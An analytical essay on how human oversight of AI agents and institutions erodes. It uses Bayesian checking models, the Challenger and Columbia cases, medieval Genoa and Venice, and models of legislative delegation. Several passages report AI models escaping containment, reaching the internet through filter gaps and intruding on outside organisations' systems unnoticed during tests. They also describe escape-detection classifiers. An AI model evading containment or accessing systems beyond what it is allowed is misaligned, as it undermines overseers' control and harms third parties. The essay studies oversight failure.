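Some of the decline in oversight may be sensible. Suppose a checker decides, output by output, whether to check an agent's work. Checking an output lowers her payoff by 1 and catches any error. Missing an error lowers it by 50, but she learns of an error only if she checks. At first, she treats every error rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean outputs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Bayes' rule weights each possible *p* by that chance, which gives an expected error rate of 1/(*n* + 2). Before any checks, the checker expects half the outputs to be wrong, and after eight clean ones she expects a tenth. Skipping the next check therefore costs her 50/(*n* + 2) on average. That exceeds the cost of a check while *n* is below 48 and equals it at *n* = 48. A checker who looks only one step ahead stops there,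 expecting 2% of outputs to be wrong.

Her estimate then stays at 2% whatever happens, because she collects no more evidence. If an update raises the error rate to 10%, each unchecked output costs 5 on average, so checking at a cost of 1 would be worthwhile, but she has no way of knowing this. She may also have been too trusting from the beginning. With a true error rate of 5%, the chance of 48 clean outputs in a row is about 8.5%, so roughly one checker in twelve stops without seeing an error. If she is as inattentive as Anthropic's testers and catches only 13.6% of errors, her estimate after 48 checks that turn up no errors should be about 15% instead of 2%.

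Each checker in this model stops abruptly, but checking across a group can decline gradually. Someone whose checks cost *c* stops after 50/*c* − 2 clean outputs, so busy people, whose checks cost more, stop earlier. The table shows a large group whose costs are spread evenly between 0.25 and 2.5.

| Clean outputs each person has seen | Share of the group still checking |
|---|---|
| 18 | 100% |
| 23 | 78% |
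| 38 | 44% |
| 48 | 33% |
| 98 | 11% |
| 198 | 0% |

The decline is smooth even though each member of the group switches from checking everything to checking nothing between one output and the next. So we cannot tell from a population's curve whether any one person's trust grew steadily. The gradual rise in automatic approval may still reflect "a steady accumulation of trust", as Anthropic suggested. Developers do differ in how much autonomy they give agents. In Wu and colleagues' survey, differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2%.

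A forward-looking checker carries on for longer because each check also tells her more about the error rate. After 48 clean outputs, one more check costs no more than the loss it prevents, and it might reveal an error. Finding one would raise her estimate of the error rate to 2/51, or nearly 4%, and she would know to keep checking. This possibility makes checking worthwhile until she has seen at least 93 clean outputs if another 1,000 are still to come, or at least 76 if only 100 are. She still stops eventually if she believes the error rate is fixed, but she should never stop entirely if she thinks it can change. Checking one output in twenty costs 0.05 per output, and if the error rate jumps to 10%, she will find an error after about 200 outputs on average.

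In 1993 Drew Fudenberg and David Levine defined a self-confirming equilibrium as one in which everybody acts optimally given their beliefs and nothing they observe contradicts those beliefs. This is a weaker requirement than Nash equilibrium, because the beliefs can still be wrong about things that nobody observes. The concept suits lapsed oversight well, since a checker who stops checking no longer sees the evidence that would make her start again.

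In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects over seven months in 2025. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The reviewers also wrote fewer comments on particular lines of code. Over the same months, approval rates for code written by people in the same projects fell, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

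Yu and colleagues think habituation, a weakened response to something seen constantly, explains this better than rational trust does. They argue that a reviewer who merely trusted the agents more would approve more but inspect just as deeply. In the checking model, however, trust reduces inspection because it makes inspection no longer worth the effort. The agents may also have improved, leaving less to comment on, and Yu and colleagues concede that they had no direct measure of code quality. Their data show that scrutiny fell, but are not enough to determine why.

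One finding from Wu and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the model, in which news of an error should raise a checker's estimate of the risk and make her more careful. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. These developers may have judged the incidents unimportant, or their approvals may have become a habit that news of incidents no longer changes.

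### When the standard of acceptable risk moves

In the model, the definition of an error never changes. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes a case in which it did. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because two rubber O-rings failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets and hot gas escaped. The original design allowed for no damage to the O-rings.

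On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, gas eroded one of the rings. Engineers at NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol examined the damage, calculated that the ring could lose much more material and still seal, and accepted the risk. Erosion appeared again on later flights, some of it worse. Each time, the engineers investigated, found a reason to think the joint would hold, and widened the range of damage they considered acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. She argued that the people involved followed NASA's procedures, without cutting corners or hiding what they knew, and that each decision looked reasonable beside the one before it.

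Reclassifying errors this way has a large effect in the checking model. With *k* errors in *n* checks, the expected error rate is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A checker who has found five small flaws in 100 outputs should put the rate at 6/102, or about 6%, and keep checking. If she decides that such flaws are normal, she counts no errors in the same 100 outputs, so her estimate falls to 1/102, or about 1%, and she stops checking. Her arithmetic is correct both times, but she has changed her definition of an error, and the model doesn't represent why.

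The shuttle's record didn't justify much confidence either. Even if we count every flight with a damaged ring as a success, the same formula gives a failure rate of 1/26, or about 4%, after the 24 safe flights before Challenger's last one. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission investigating the accident, reported that some NASA managers put the risk at 1 in 100,000.

Standards seem to be changing in programming too. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026), which covers one software company's experience, describes human oversight as temporary scaffolding that developers discard at their own pace. In a conversation on Simon Willison's weblog, an Anthropic employee recalled having to read permission prompts when an earlier Claude model came out. He marvelled at "how much amnesia we have" and said he no longer remembered pressing "yes". Within a couple of years,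 approving each action had gone from the normal way to work to something that beginners do. Programmers who have forgotten the practice are unlikely to ask what it was for, though giving it up may not matter much if human approval catches as little as Anthropic's test suggests.

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen offered a more general account in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured an organisation's daily work as moving within a space bounded by bankruptcy, unbearable workload and accidents. Managers push work away from bankruptcy by demanding efficiency, and staff push it away from overload by finding easier ways to do things. Both pressures move it towards accidents. People vary how they work from day to day, and the variations that save money or effort tend to last.

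Rasmussen also explained why nobody notices the decline. Dangerous systems usually have several layers of protection, so someone who neglects one sees no ill effect as long as the others hold. Each person's shortcut is safe only because of precautions that other people may also be neglecting. A programmer may approve a command without checking it because a colleague will review the code, while the colleague relies on automated tests that don't cover commands. Only 20% of the developers who responded to Wu and colleagues kept logs of their agents' actions or audited them.

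*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an interview study of how people oversee AI agents, also found pressure for efficiency. One participant feared falling behind "because others are using AI tools". Another reported that their coding skills were getting rusty, which would make any remaining checks less effective. In the model, a check always lowers the payoff by 1. On Rasmussen's account, this loss grows over time, because each check delays the work more as colleagues and competitors speed up.

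A theorist could put some of this into an equilibrium model by treating the standard of acceptable risk as a quasi-parameter that loosens slightly whenever a flaw does no harm. Such a model could reproduce NASA's path, but it would leave out most of what Vaughan found, which was how engineers used test results and safety margins to persuade one another that each step was justified.

### Defaults and crises

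Gradual decline can involve discrete choices, though accounts of it often suggest otherwise. NASA officials formally accepted the risk before each launch, and a programmer using a coding agent switches to automatic approval at a particular moment. In August 2026 Anthropic replaced human approval of each action with its automatic filter as the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. It argued that many people were already approving actions without reading them. Practice had drifted first, and the formal rule then changed to match it, which closed the gap between the two without restoring human checking.

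In the interviews in *Looks Fine to Me*, participants chose how closely to oversee the AI based on the stakes, the time they had and their confidence in it, much as a rational checker would. But some of them also drifted into checking less without noticing it at the time.

AI companies made larger decisions about their own oversight that year. An OpenAI model escaped its containment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed in August that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI also conceded that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which models used tools. It estimated that the new automated monitoring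 uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

The attack on Hugging Face led Anthropic to review its own records. It examined 141,006 evaluations, according to Defense One's *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing* (2026). Anthropic began reading transcripts on 23 July, found some in which Claude might have reached the internet, and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. The earliest intrusions dated from April. Fortune (2026) reported that none of the affected organisations had detected the intrusions. The evidence had been in the transcripts for about three months, but nobody had reviewed them for this purpose. The case therefore closely fits the model's assumption that errors are found only if someone checks.

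More resets followed. In mid-August, Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported the pause and said that staff reassigned to security had to meet set criteria before returning to their old jobs. About 150 product engineers had moved, according to Fortune (2026). In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

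OpenAI needed a second reset within weeks of its first. On 20 September an agent in a training run found a gap in the filter meant to keep it off the internet. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reports that in October the company decided to cut off all internet access during frontier training.

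The checking model can produce this stop-and-start pattern if it allows outsiders to discover errors. If a checker stops after 48 clean outputs and someone outside then finds an error in the next one, her estimate of the error rate jumps to nearly 4% and she starts checking again. After 49 more clean outputs, the estimate is back at 2% and she stops. Each discovered error leads to another period of checking, after which the decline resumes. The laboratories' record fits this pattern more closely than it fits steady decay.

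Not every reset restores lost vigilance, though. OpenAI's models had changed, and there is no sign that the company had once monitored all its tool-using runs and then stopped. Axios noted that most of OpenAI's safety framework dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that in July the company had already paused internal access to a model built for long tasks, after it failed in ways that existing tests had missed. This is more like a minimum wage that stays fixed while conditions change than a caseworker who stops reading files.

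The resets may also last longer than the model implies, because the companies changed their equipment as well as their beliefs. A severed internet connection stays severed until somebody decides to restore it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks apparent escape attempts during tests, ends the task and alerts a person. Its checks don't become less thorough after fifty uneventful sessions. But people decide how much computing power it gets and what counts as an alarm, and they are still subject to the pressures Rasmussen described.

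NASA redesigned the joint and reorganised its safety oversight after Challenger, but a similar problem recurred. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry because insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, although the design requirements prohibited this, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. Vaughan contributed to the official investigation, which explicitly drew the parallel with Challenger.

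A crisis can interrupt the decline only if somebody sees the damage. The attack on Hugging Face became public, but the three organisations that Claude entered learned of the intrusions only because Anthropic investigated and told them. An applicant harmed by one of the housing office's mistakes sees only their own refusal. Unless appeals or audits bring those cases together, the office's checking could decline for years without a crisis to restart it.

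## Genoa and Venice: institutions that strengthen or undermine themselves

Greif and Laitin try to use equilibrium analysis to explain how the conditions for a seemingly sudden crisis can build for decades. They answer Hall and Taylor's objection by arguing that an institution can slowly alter the conditions that make it an equilibrium. Their main example is Genoa and Venice, two medieval trading republics that began with similar governments. Genoa fell repeatedly into civil war, while Venice kept order and stayed rich.

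### Why behaviour outlasts its supports

An institution is self-enforcing if everyone's behaviour is a best response to everyone else's. This describes a single moment and doesn't show how much conditions could change before people stopped complying. Greif and Laitin call an institution self-reinforcing if its own operation widens the range of conditions under which people would comply, and self-undermining if its operation narrows that range. It does either by changing quasi-parameters, such as wealth, skill or loyalty, which an analyst treats as fixed when asking whether people will comply this year and as variable when asking whether they will still comply in thirty years.

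An institution can reinforce itself even as its benefits fall. A state pension helps people live longer and gives them less reason to have children who could support them in old age. With more pensioners per worker, the scheme becomes a worse deal. But pensioners also become a larger share of voters, which makes it harder to abolish.

A self-undermining institution may show no sign of trouble for a long time, and Greif and Laitin give three reasons. The first is that people rarely know all the conditions that make a rule work, such as how wealthy or patient everyone else is, but they can see what others do. They learn what to expect from a long-established rule, much as a buyer who knows nothing about the harvest learns from the market price. As long as other people carry on as before, nobody has evidence that anything has changed.

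People also have limited attention. A rule is useful partly because people can follow it without thinking, but someone who isn't thinking about a rule will miss small changes in what supports it. Anyone who does notice may prefer to keep quiet.

Finally, even when everyone sees the change, they still have to coordinate on a replacement. They may want different ones, or each may wait for somebody else to organise it. Hall's *Historical Institutionalism in Rationalist and Sociological Perspective* adds, from Shepsle's work on legislatures, that people often keep a rule they dislike because they can't predict how they would fare under another.

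Behaviour can therefore stay the same until a crisis reveals that it is no longer a best response. Political scientists call long stability broken by abrupt change "punctuated equilibrium". In Greif and Laitin's version, the abrupt change in behaviour follows gradual change that was not visible.

### Genoa

The Genoese set up a self-governing commune shortly after 1096 and elected consuls to run it. Two clans, the Manecianos and the Carmadinos, had the most important ships and soldiers. Each believed the other would seize the city if it could, and kept enough military strength to deter an attack.

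Greif, in *Building a State*, argues that this peace held back Genoa's trade. The city lived largely by piracy, though it could have earned more from trade. To trade profitably, merchants needed privileges from foreign rulers, such as lower customs duties or a quarter in a port, and Genoa could win these only if both clans contributed forces. But every new privilege made control of the city more valuable, so each clan would have had to spend more on deterring the other from seizing it. After some early gains during the First Crusade, the clans mostly stopped cooperating. Pisa, which had at most 60% of Genoa's population, held privileges from Spain to Byzantium by 1154. One clan dominated Pisa, so that clan had no strong rival at home to deter.

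In 1154 Frederick Barbarossa, the German ruler and Genoa's nominal overlord, crossed the Alps with a large army to regain control of northern Italy. A clan that seized Genoa might now lose it to him. That year, members of both clans served together as consuls for the first time in 49 years. By 1162 Genoa had privileges in all the main trading centres around the Mediterranean. Its recorded long-distance trade peaked at fourteen times the 1155 level, although the figures come from one scribe's register, the only register that survives from those years.

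The imperial threat ended unexpectedly in 1164. The Genoese had prepared a fleet to help Barbarossa conquer Sicily, but civil war resumed in Germany and he didn't come. The clans had kept the peace for half a century before 1154 without an imperial threat, but after this one ended they fought each other from 1164 to 1169 and again from 1189 to 1194.

An inequality much cruder than Greif's own model helps to explain the difference. Suppose a clan refrains from attacking as long as

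*pW* ≤ *C* + *T*

Here *p* is the clan's chance of winning, *W* is the value of controlling the city, *C* is the cost of fighting, and *T* is the further loss the clan should expect from a foreign enemy if it fights. The numbers below are invented, and *p* is 0.5 and *C* is 20 throughout.

| Period | *W* | *T* | Expected gain, *pW* | Expected loss, *C* + *T* | Does peace hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
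| Before 1154 | 30 | 0 | 15 | 20 | Yes |
| 1154 to 1164 | 70 | 30 | 35 | 50 | Yes |
| After 1164 | 70 | 0 | 35 | 20 | No |

The threat is zero both before 1154 and after 1164, so its absence alone can't explain the war. Peace came to depend on Barbarossa when *W* passed 40, sometime during the prosperous years. Nobody behaved differently at that point, and the only visible change was the city's growing wealth.

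The inequality also gives a precise meaning to "self-undermining". If the two clans' chances of winning add up to 1 and there is no foreign threat, peace at *W* = 30 survives only if each clan's chance is between a third and two-thirds. At *W* = 40 it survives only if their chances are equal, and above 40 it cannot survive under any balance of arms. Small differences in strength therefore became more dangerous as the city grew richer, which fits the evidence that the clans were building fortified towers in the 1140s, during a period of internal peace.

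The change in Genoa came partly from outside, however. The clans had limited the city's wealth until Barbarossa's arrival made it safe to let it grow, and his absence then set off the war. Greif and Laitin acknowledge this, but argue that outside events alone don't explain the outcome. That seems right, since Genoa had peace in one decade and war in another, though it lacked a foreign enemy in both. But one city is weak evidence for a general theory, and other things that changed in those ten years might explain the difference.

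### The hired outsider

In 1194 Barbarossa's son, Henry VI, wanted Genoese ships for his own attack on Sicily. The Carmadinos refused to contribute under the old system and threatened to found a rival commune. Henry's agent proposed that Genoa accept a podestà, an outsider who would be its military commander, judge and administrator. The podestà usually served for one year and brought his own soldiers. The Genoese agreed. They later kept the office but chose the podestà themselves, against the emperor's wishes.

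The podestà had to be strong enough to turn a fight in favour of whichever clan was attacked, but not so strong that he could make himself dictator or sell his help to one clan and force it to pay after it won. If he could not force payment, he did better to collect his generous salary. The Genoese reinforced this balance with rules. The podestà and his relatives could not marry, buy property or do business in the city, and he had to stay for fifteen days after his term while auditors examined his conduct.

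In the inequality, the podestà lowered *p*. If he cut an attacker's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.25, the expected gain at *W* = 70 would be 17.5, less than the 20 it costs to fight. Peace would then hold without a foreign threat, but it would fail again once the city was worth more than 80. By 1314, Genoa's trade was more than 46 times its 1160 level.

The podestà system lasted until 1339, but it left the clans armed. Families merged into *alberghi*, alliances that took a common surname. The commoners whom the clans had courted as clients became rich and organised enough to form their own faction. Greif and Laitin conclude that the podestà contained the clans' rivalry but did not remove its causes.

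Greif and Laitin argue that the Genoese adopted a podestà rather than abolish the clans' private forces because people usually repair a failed institution with the parts they already have. The clans were the ones agreeing to the change, and neither would have disarmed first. The podestà was also familiar, since other Italian cities had already tried single administrators. This fits Hall's argument that people are more willing to support a reform if they have seen something similar work. The direction of change is therefore path dependent even when a crisis makes the change possible.

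### Venice

Venetian clans had also fought for centuries, in their case over the office of Doge, the head of state. As Byzantine naval power declined in the eleventh century, the Venetians had more to gain from working together, and they began to limit the Doge's power. From 1032, councils advised the Doge, and from 1172, he was not supposed to act against his councillors' advice.

The Venetians also made elections very hard to fix. To choose a Doge, they drew a committee of thirty by lot from the Great Council, which included members of all the main clans. Nine more rounds of drawing lots and choosing delegates followed before a candidate's name reached the assembly. No family could have two members on the same committee. Similar but simpler procedures filled many other offices, whose holders served short terms. A clan could not expect to gain much by buying supporters or building towers.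 All the important clans shared in the republic's profits, so they had a reason to join forces against any clan that tried to take over the republic.

Suppose Venice had ten equally strong clans, so that a clan attacking the other nine had about a 0.1 chance of winning. With *C* still at 20, peace would hold until the city was worth 200, five times the limit for Genoa without a podestà. But growing wealth would eventually undermine Venice too, unless *p* fell faster than *W* rose.

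Greif and Laitin argue that something like this happened, because Venetian clans had little reason to fortify their houses or to teach their children loyalty to the clan above the city. Their evidence is thinner here than for Genoa, where Greif could count consuls and trace trade. They propose checking whether Venetians married outside their clans more often than the Genoese did, as they should have if clans mattered less in Venice. Marriage records could show this, but Greif and Laitin had not yet examined them for that purpose.

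Puga and Trefler complicate the contrast between the two cities in *International Trade and Institutional Change*. They argue that long-distance trade enriched a broad group of Venetian merchants, who used their new wealth to push for the reforms of 1032 and 1172. But trade also made a small group of merchants especially rich, which helped them shut competitors out of government from 1297. Greif and Laitin mention that the ruling nobility admitted rising families several times, but they don't discuss this closure.

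Both accounts can be true, since peace among the noble clans could grow more secure while outsiders found it harder to join them. So anyone who calls Venice self-reinforcing should say which behaviour they mean. The housing office could likewise reinforce the habit of signing every decision while undermining the habit of reading the decisions.

### Testing an oversight norm

Suppose the city's auditor samples the housing office's decisions and reprimands caseworkers who let errors through. A caseworker checks files carefully as long as the effort is no greater than the benefit she sees in catching errors plus the reprimand she expects to avoid. In the first year, the effort is 20 and the benefit is 30, so she would check even without an auditor.

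By the eighth year, the AI system's decisions have drawn few complaints, and managers have stopped replacing caseworkers who leave. Each remaining caseworker has a longer queue, so careful checking now costs her 35. She has also had less practice at deciding cases herself and finds fewer errors, so the benefit of checking has fallen to 15. Avoiding the expected reprimand adds 25, for a total of 40, so she still checks. Then the city cuts the audit to save money, and she stops. The audit plays the same role here as Barbarossa did in Genoa. An inquiry would probably blame the cut alone, although she would have kept checking if the same cut had come in the first year.

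We need evidence of two things before we call expertise and staffing quasi-parameters. Checking must depend on them, so that it would stop if they fell far enough, and the institution itself must be lowering them. Staffing is an ordinary outside condition if posts are empty because the city lost tax revenue, but the decline comes from within if they are empty because managers think the AI system has made caseworkers less necessary. Comparing offices that had the same budget but adopted AI at different times would help separate these causes.

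Small declines must also leave checking unchanged at first, because people don't notice them or don't see where they lead. Everybody in the office can see how many colleagues have left, but they may not realise how close they are to the point where checking stops being worthwhile. If caseworkers immediately check a little less after each departure, they are responding to their workload, and an ordinary equilibrium model is enough.

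### If people see it coming

Greif and Laitin describe an awkward feature of their model in an appendix. The model is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating now changes the reward for cooperating later. Suppose two players at first get 10 each in a round when both cooperate, and nothing when both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 more than the cooperative reward and the other loses 20. Each round of mutual cooperation lowers the cooperative reward by 1, and the players value a payoff in the next round at 60% of the same payoff now.

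First suppose that the players don't know about the decline and assume each round's reward will last forever. A permanent reward of 10 is worth 10/0.4 = 25 to them. Defecting would bring 15 once and nothing afterwards, so they cooperate. They still cooperate in the seventh round, when the reward is 4, because cooperating is worth 10 and defecting 9. In the eighth round the reward is 3, so cooperating is worth 7.5 and defecting 8. Cooperation ends there, even though the players have followed the same strategy for the same reason throughout.

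If they know the whole schedule, they can see that the reward will eventually run out. In the last round in which cooperation could still benefit them, neither has future gains to protect, so both defect. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they never cooperate. In the model, then, an institution that undermines itself can last only among people who don't see that it is undermining itself.

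This seems too strong for Genoa. In Greif's own account, the clans limited the city's privileges before 1154 because they understood that wealth would make the peace harder to keep. They were unprepared for the sudden end of the imperial threat.

Greif and Laitin reply that people who foresee trouble can do more than cooperate or defect. The Genoese, for example, created a new office. They add that cooperation unravels only if people know when it will end, so uncertainty about the date can keep them cooperating, and that people who recognise a problem may have no incentive to act on it. A caseworker who knows her skills are fading, for instance, can't fill her office's empty posts, and practising on her own time won't shorten the queue.

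Greif and Laitin deliberately chose a repeated game, in which everyone treats the situation as stable, over a dynamic game, in which players consider how today's actions will change tomorrow's conditions. They thought a dynamic game required more information than people have and more calculation than they can do, and that a repeated game was closer to how people actually decide. This makes their model suitable for drift that nobody notices, but less suitable for programmers who know they are checking less and have decided that it is worth it.

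### Change without a breaking point

In all these examples, people comply fully up to a threshold and then stop. Historical institutionalists, who study how institutions develop over long periods, often find more gradual change. Streeck and Thelen (2005), in *Beyond continuity*, describe political economies transformed by an accumulation of small changes. Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, give the example of the British House of Lords, a chamber of hereditary aristocrats that lost powers in 1911, gained life peers in 1958 and lost most of its hereditary members around 2000. By then it had become a significant defender of civil liberties without any single reform having made it one.

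Mahoney and Thelen locate much gradual change in the gap between a rule and how people apply it. No rule is precise enough to settle every case. If unemployed people must be "actively seeking work", officials have to decide what counts as seeking. Many equilibrium accounts leave no room for this gap because they define the institution as the behaviour people expect of one another. Mahoney and Thelen instead treat compliance as variable and contested. In 1964, for example, Congress created a deliberately weak agency to enforce equal opportunity in employment, but officials, civil rights groups and courts interpreted the law so broadly that the United States ended up with one of the world's strongest affirmative action systems.

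Mahoney and Thelen also predict which kind of change will occur. They expect drift when opponents can block reform and a rule leaves much room for interpretation. If the rule leaves little room but opponents can still block reform, they expect layering, in which reformers add new rules beside the old ones. When opponents are weak, reformers can turn an ambiguous institution to new purposes or replace a precise one outright. The housing office's rule that a caseworker must "examine" each application leaves a lot of room for interpretation. If the caseworkers' union would block any attempt to rewrite it, Mahoney and Thelen would expect drift.

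The modest decline in scrutiny that Yu and colleagues found among code reviewers looks more like Mahoney and Thelen's picture than like Genoa. Greif and Laitin could answer that, as in the checking model, a group's scrutiny can decline smoothly even if each member has a sharp threshold. They could also point out that while Genoa's clans kept the peace until war broke out in 1164, they were steadily building towers and recruiting clients. Whether change looks gradual or sudden depends partly on which behaviour the analyst chooses to explain.

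These answers work less well when the meaning of compliance changes, as when the caseworkers' shared idea of "examining" an application narrows. That idea could be called a quasi-parameter, but the caseworkers may never believe they have stopped complying, so there may be no threshold to model. Mahoney and Thelen also have some difficulty here, because they attribute most change to people who exploit ambiguity or benefit from neglect, and the caseworkers may be doing neither.

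Mahoney and Thelen object more directly that Greif and Laitin give no way to tell in advance which conditions are quasi-parameters. After a collapse, it is easy to find something that had been declining and say that the institution depended on it. Greif and Laitin partly concede this, writing that models fitted to known cases retain a "tautological residue" until someone tests them on other evidence, which is why they suggested using the marriage records. Greif and Kingston defend the wider approach on similar grounds. They say it doesn't require people always to be rational, but it should yield predictions that evidence can refute.

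Greif and Laitin did make one forecast of this kind. Alongside the Italian cities, they compared ethnic politics in Estonia and Nigeria, and they named the quasi-parameter, the ethnic make-up of the population, before the outcome was known. Russian speakers in Estonia had good reasons to learn Estonian and join the majority, so Greif and Laitin expected the division between the two groups to fade over a generation or more, perhaps leaving class as the main division. In Nigeria, groups that could show they were distinct from their state's rulers could claim their own state and a share of the oil revenue. The country went from three regions at independence to 36 states by 1999, and Greif and Laitin expected tribal politics to persist.

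Someone studying AI oversight could do the same by measuring caseworkers' skill and staffing in fifty housing offices before a round of audit cuts, then predicting which offices would stop checking. If only the offices with worn-down skills and long queues stopped, that would be good evidence for Greif and Laitin's account. If checking had already been falling a little each month in every office, the evidence would favor Mahoney and Thelen's.

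## Delegation chosen step by step: legislatures and constitutions

Greif and Laitin avoided dynamic games because they doubted that people calculate so far ahead. Other theorists assume that people do, yet in their models institutions still give power away or slide slowly towards something few members wanted at the start. These models suggest that drift need not come from inattention. They apply less well to the housing office, where nobody foresaw what would happen by the fifth year.

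### Why a divided council delegates

One of Callander and Krehbiel's examples of drift is the American tax treatment of "carried interest", which began as a way to encourage investment in property. It later allowed managers of private equity funds to pay the lower capital gains rate on their fees, although nobody had changed the policy.

In their model, a policy *p* produces an outcome

*x* = *p* + *ω*

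where *ω* is the state of the world. There are two periods, and *ω* is 0 in the first. It then moves to +*γ* or −*γ* with equal probability, and everybody sees which before acting. Each legislator has a preferred outcome and suffers a loss equal to the square of the distance from it. A new law needs a supermajority, so two pivotal legislators, one on each side of the median, must both accept it. The law can fix the policy itself, which Callander and Krehbiel call a decree, or it can let an agency choose. The agency has a preferred outcome too.

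Suppose the council above the housing office sets how generous housing benefit is. The strict pivot wants an outcome of −1, and the generous pivot wants 1. The median councillor and the agency both want 0, the present decree is 0, and *γ* is 0.8. If rents fall, a fixed payment covers more than the council intended and the outcome moves to 0.8, while if rents rise, it moves to −0.8.

| Shift | Outcome under the decree | Strict pivot's loss | Generous pivot's loss | Outcome if the agency chooses | Each pivot's loss |
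|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.8 | 0.8 | 3.24 | 0.04 | 0 | 1 |
| −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.04 | 3.24 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 0 | 1 |

After a fall in rents, the generous pivot loses only 0.04, so she blocks any law that would bring the outcome back to 0, where she would lose 1. After a rise, the strict pivot blocks such a law for the same reason. So the council cannot correct either shift, and each pivot expects to lose 1.64 in the second period.

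An agency with full discretion would set the policy at −0.8 or 0.8, whichever cancels the shift, and each pivot would lose 1 for certain. Each pivot also loses 1 in the first period, whether or not they delegate. Both therefore vote to delegate, even though they could not agree on any new decree.

If they instead promised each other to correct whatever shift occurs, the promise wouldn't be credible, because the pivot who gains from the shift would do better to break it. Ben's threat to skip checking wasn't credible for the same reason. Delegation doesn't depend on a promise, because taking back the agency's power would require both pivots' votes, and any outcome other than 0 is worse for one of them. The supermajority rule that stops the council from updating its own decree thus also makes the delegation permanent in practice. Delegation is worthwhile to the councillors because they foresee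 this.

In Callander and Krehbiel's model, drift causes the delegation. If the world never shifts, the legislature keeps the decision to itself. The larger the shift, the more bias the pivots will tolerate in the agency. When the shift, *γ*, is 0.8, both would accept an agency whose preferred outcome lies anywhere between about −0.15 and 0.15. When *γ* is 0.4, the range is only about −0.04 to 0.04, so doubling the shift makes the tolerable bias almost four times as large.

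Callander and Krehbiel had human agencies in mind, but the agency could be an AI system that resets benefit levels every month. By their logic, a divided council should delegate to AI sooner than a united one, because a united council could correct each shift itself. A divided council should also accept a more biased system when the world changes faster, and AI may itself speed up the change. This is close to drift in Hacker and Pierson's strict sense, since the pivots know the alternative and would block it.

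### An agent whose aims move

The model holds the agency's aims fixed, which is a large assumption for an AI system that its developer retrains every few months. Suppose that after the council delegates, the system's preferred outcome moves from 0 to either *g* or −*g*, with equal probability. Each pivot's expected loss in the second period becomes 1 + *g*². If *g* is 0.8, the expected loss is 1.64, the same as under the decree. Delegation replaces the risk of drift in the world with the risk of drift in the agent, so the pivots gain only if the agent drifts less than the world does.

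A drift in one direction is worse. If the strict pivot foresees that the system's aim is certain to end up at 0.5, she refuses to delegate, because she would lose 2.25 in the second period. If she doesn't foresee it, she agrees and then can't undo the delegation, because the generous pivot now loses only 0.25 and blocks any recall. The protection that made delegation attractive also protects an agent whose aim has changed. Kulveit and colleagues raise a similar concern that lost influence may be hard to recover, though the agency in Callander and Krehbiel's model never drifts this way.

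Courts may not supply the missing correction. Callander and Krehbiel mention work by the political scientist Martin Shapiro, who found that legislatures in the United States, Britain and France leave nearly all the power they delegate unconstrained, and that judges step in only as a last resort, against arbitrary decisions. A system whose aims have moved from 0 to 0.5 may never make a decision that a judge would call arbitrary.

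The council could also write limits into the law. The limits in Callander and Krehbiel's model serve a different purpose. In one of their examples, the pivots want 0 and 2, the median legislator wants something below 1, the decree is at 1.5, and the shifts are 0.5 in either direction. If the agency also wants 1.5 and faces no limits, it would hold the outcome at 1.5 whatever the shift, and both pivots would prefer that to the decree.

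The median legislator, who proposes the law, can do better by capping the policy at about 1.63. If the world shifts by −0.5, the agency needs a policy of 2 to restore the outcome, but the cap prevents this and the outcome falls to about 1.13, which is nearer to what the median wants. The pivot at 2 still votes for the law because she is no worse off than under the decree. The legislature gives up some stability in outcomes so that one side gets more of what it wants. A cap on an AI system's discretion could likewise be a precaution against changes in the system, or it could be a way for whoever drafted it to gain when circumstances change.

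This model describes a vote, though, and the housing office never held one. It explains why a council might pass a law that lets software set benefit levels, but it does little to explain why caseworkers stop reading files while the law still requires them to examine each one.

### Repairs that have a price

In Callander and Krehbiel's model, conditions change only once, and one side always gains from the change. In practice, laws go out of date repeatedly, often in ways that hurt everybody. Callander and Martin (2025), in *Policy Decay and Political Competition*, call this policy decay. Their example is twentieth-century copyright law, which is poorly suited to the training of language models. In their model, decay grows by a random amount each period until a new law removes it. One party proposes the law, and the other accepts or rejects it.

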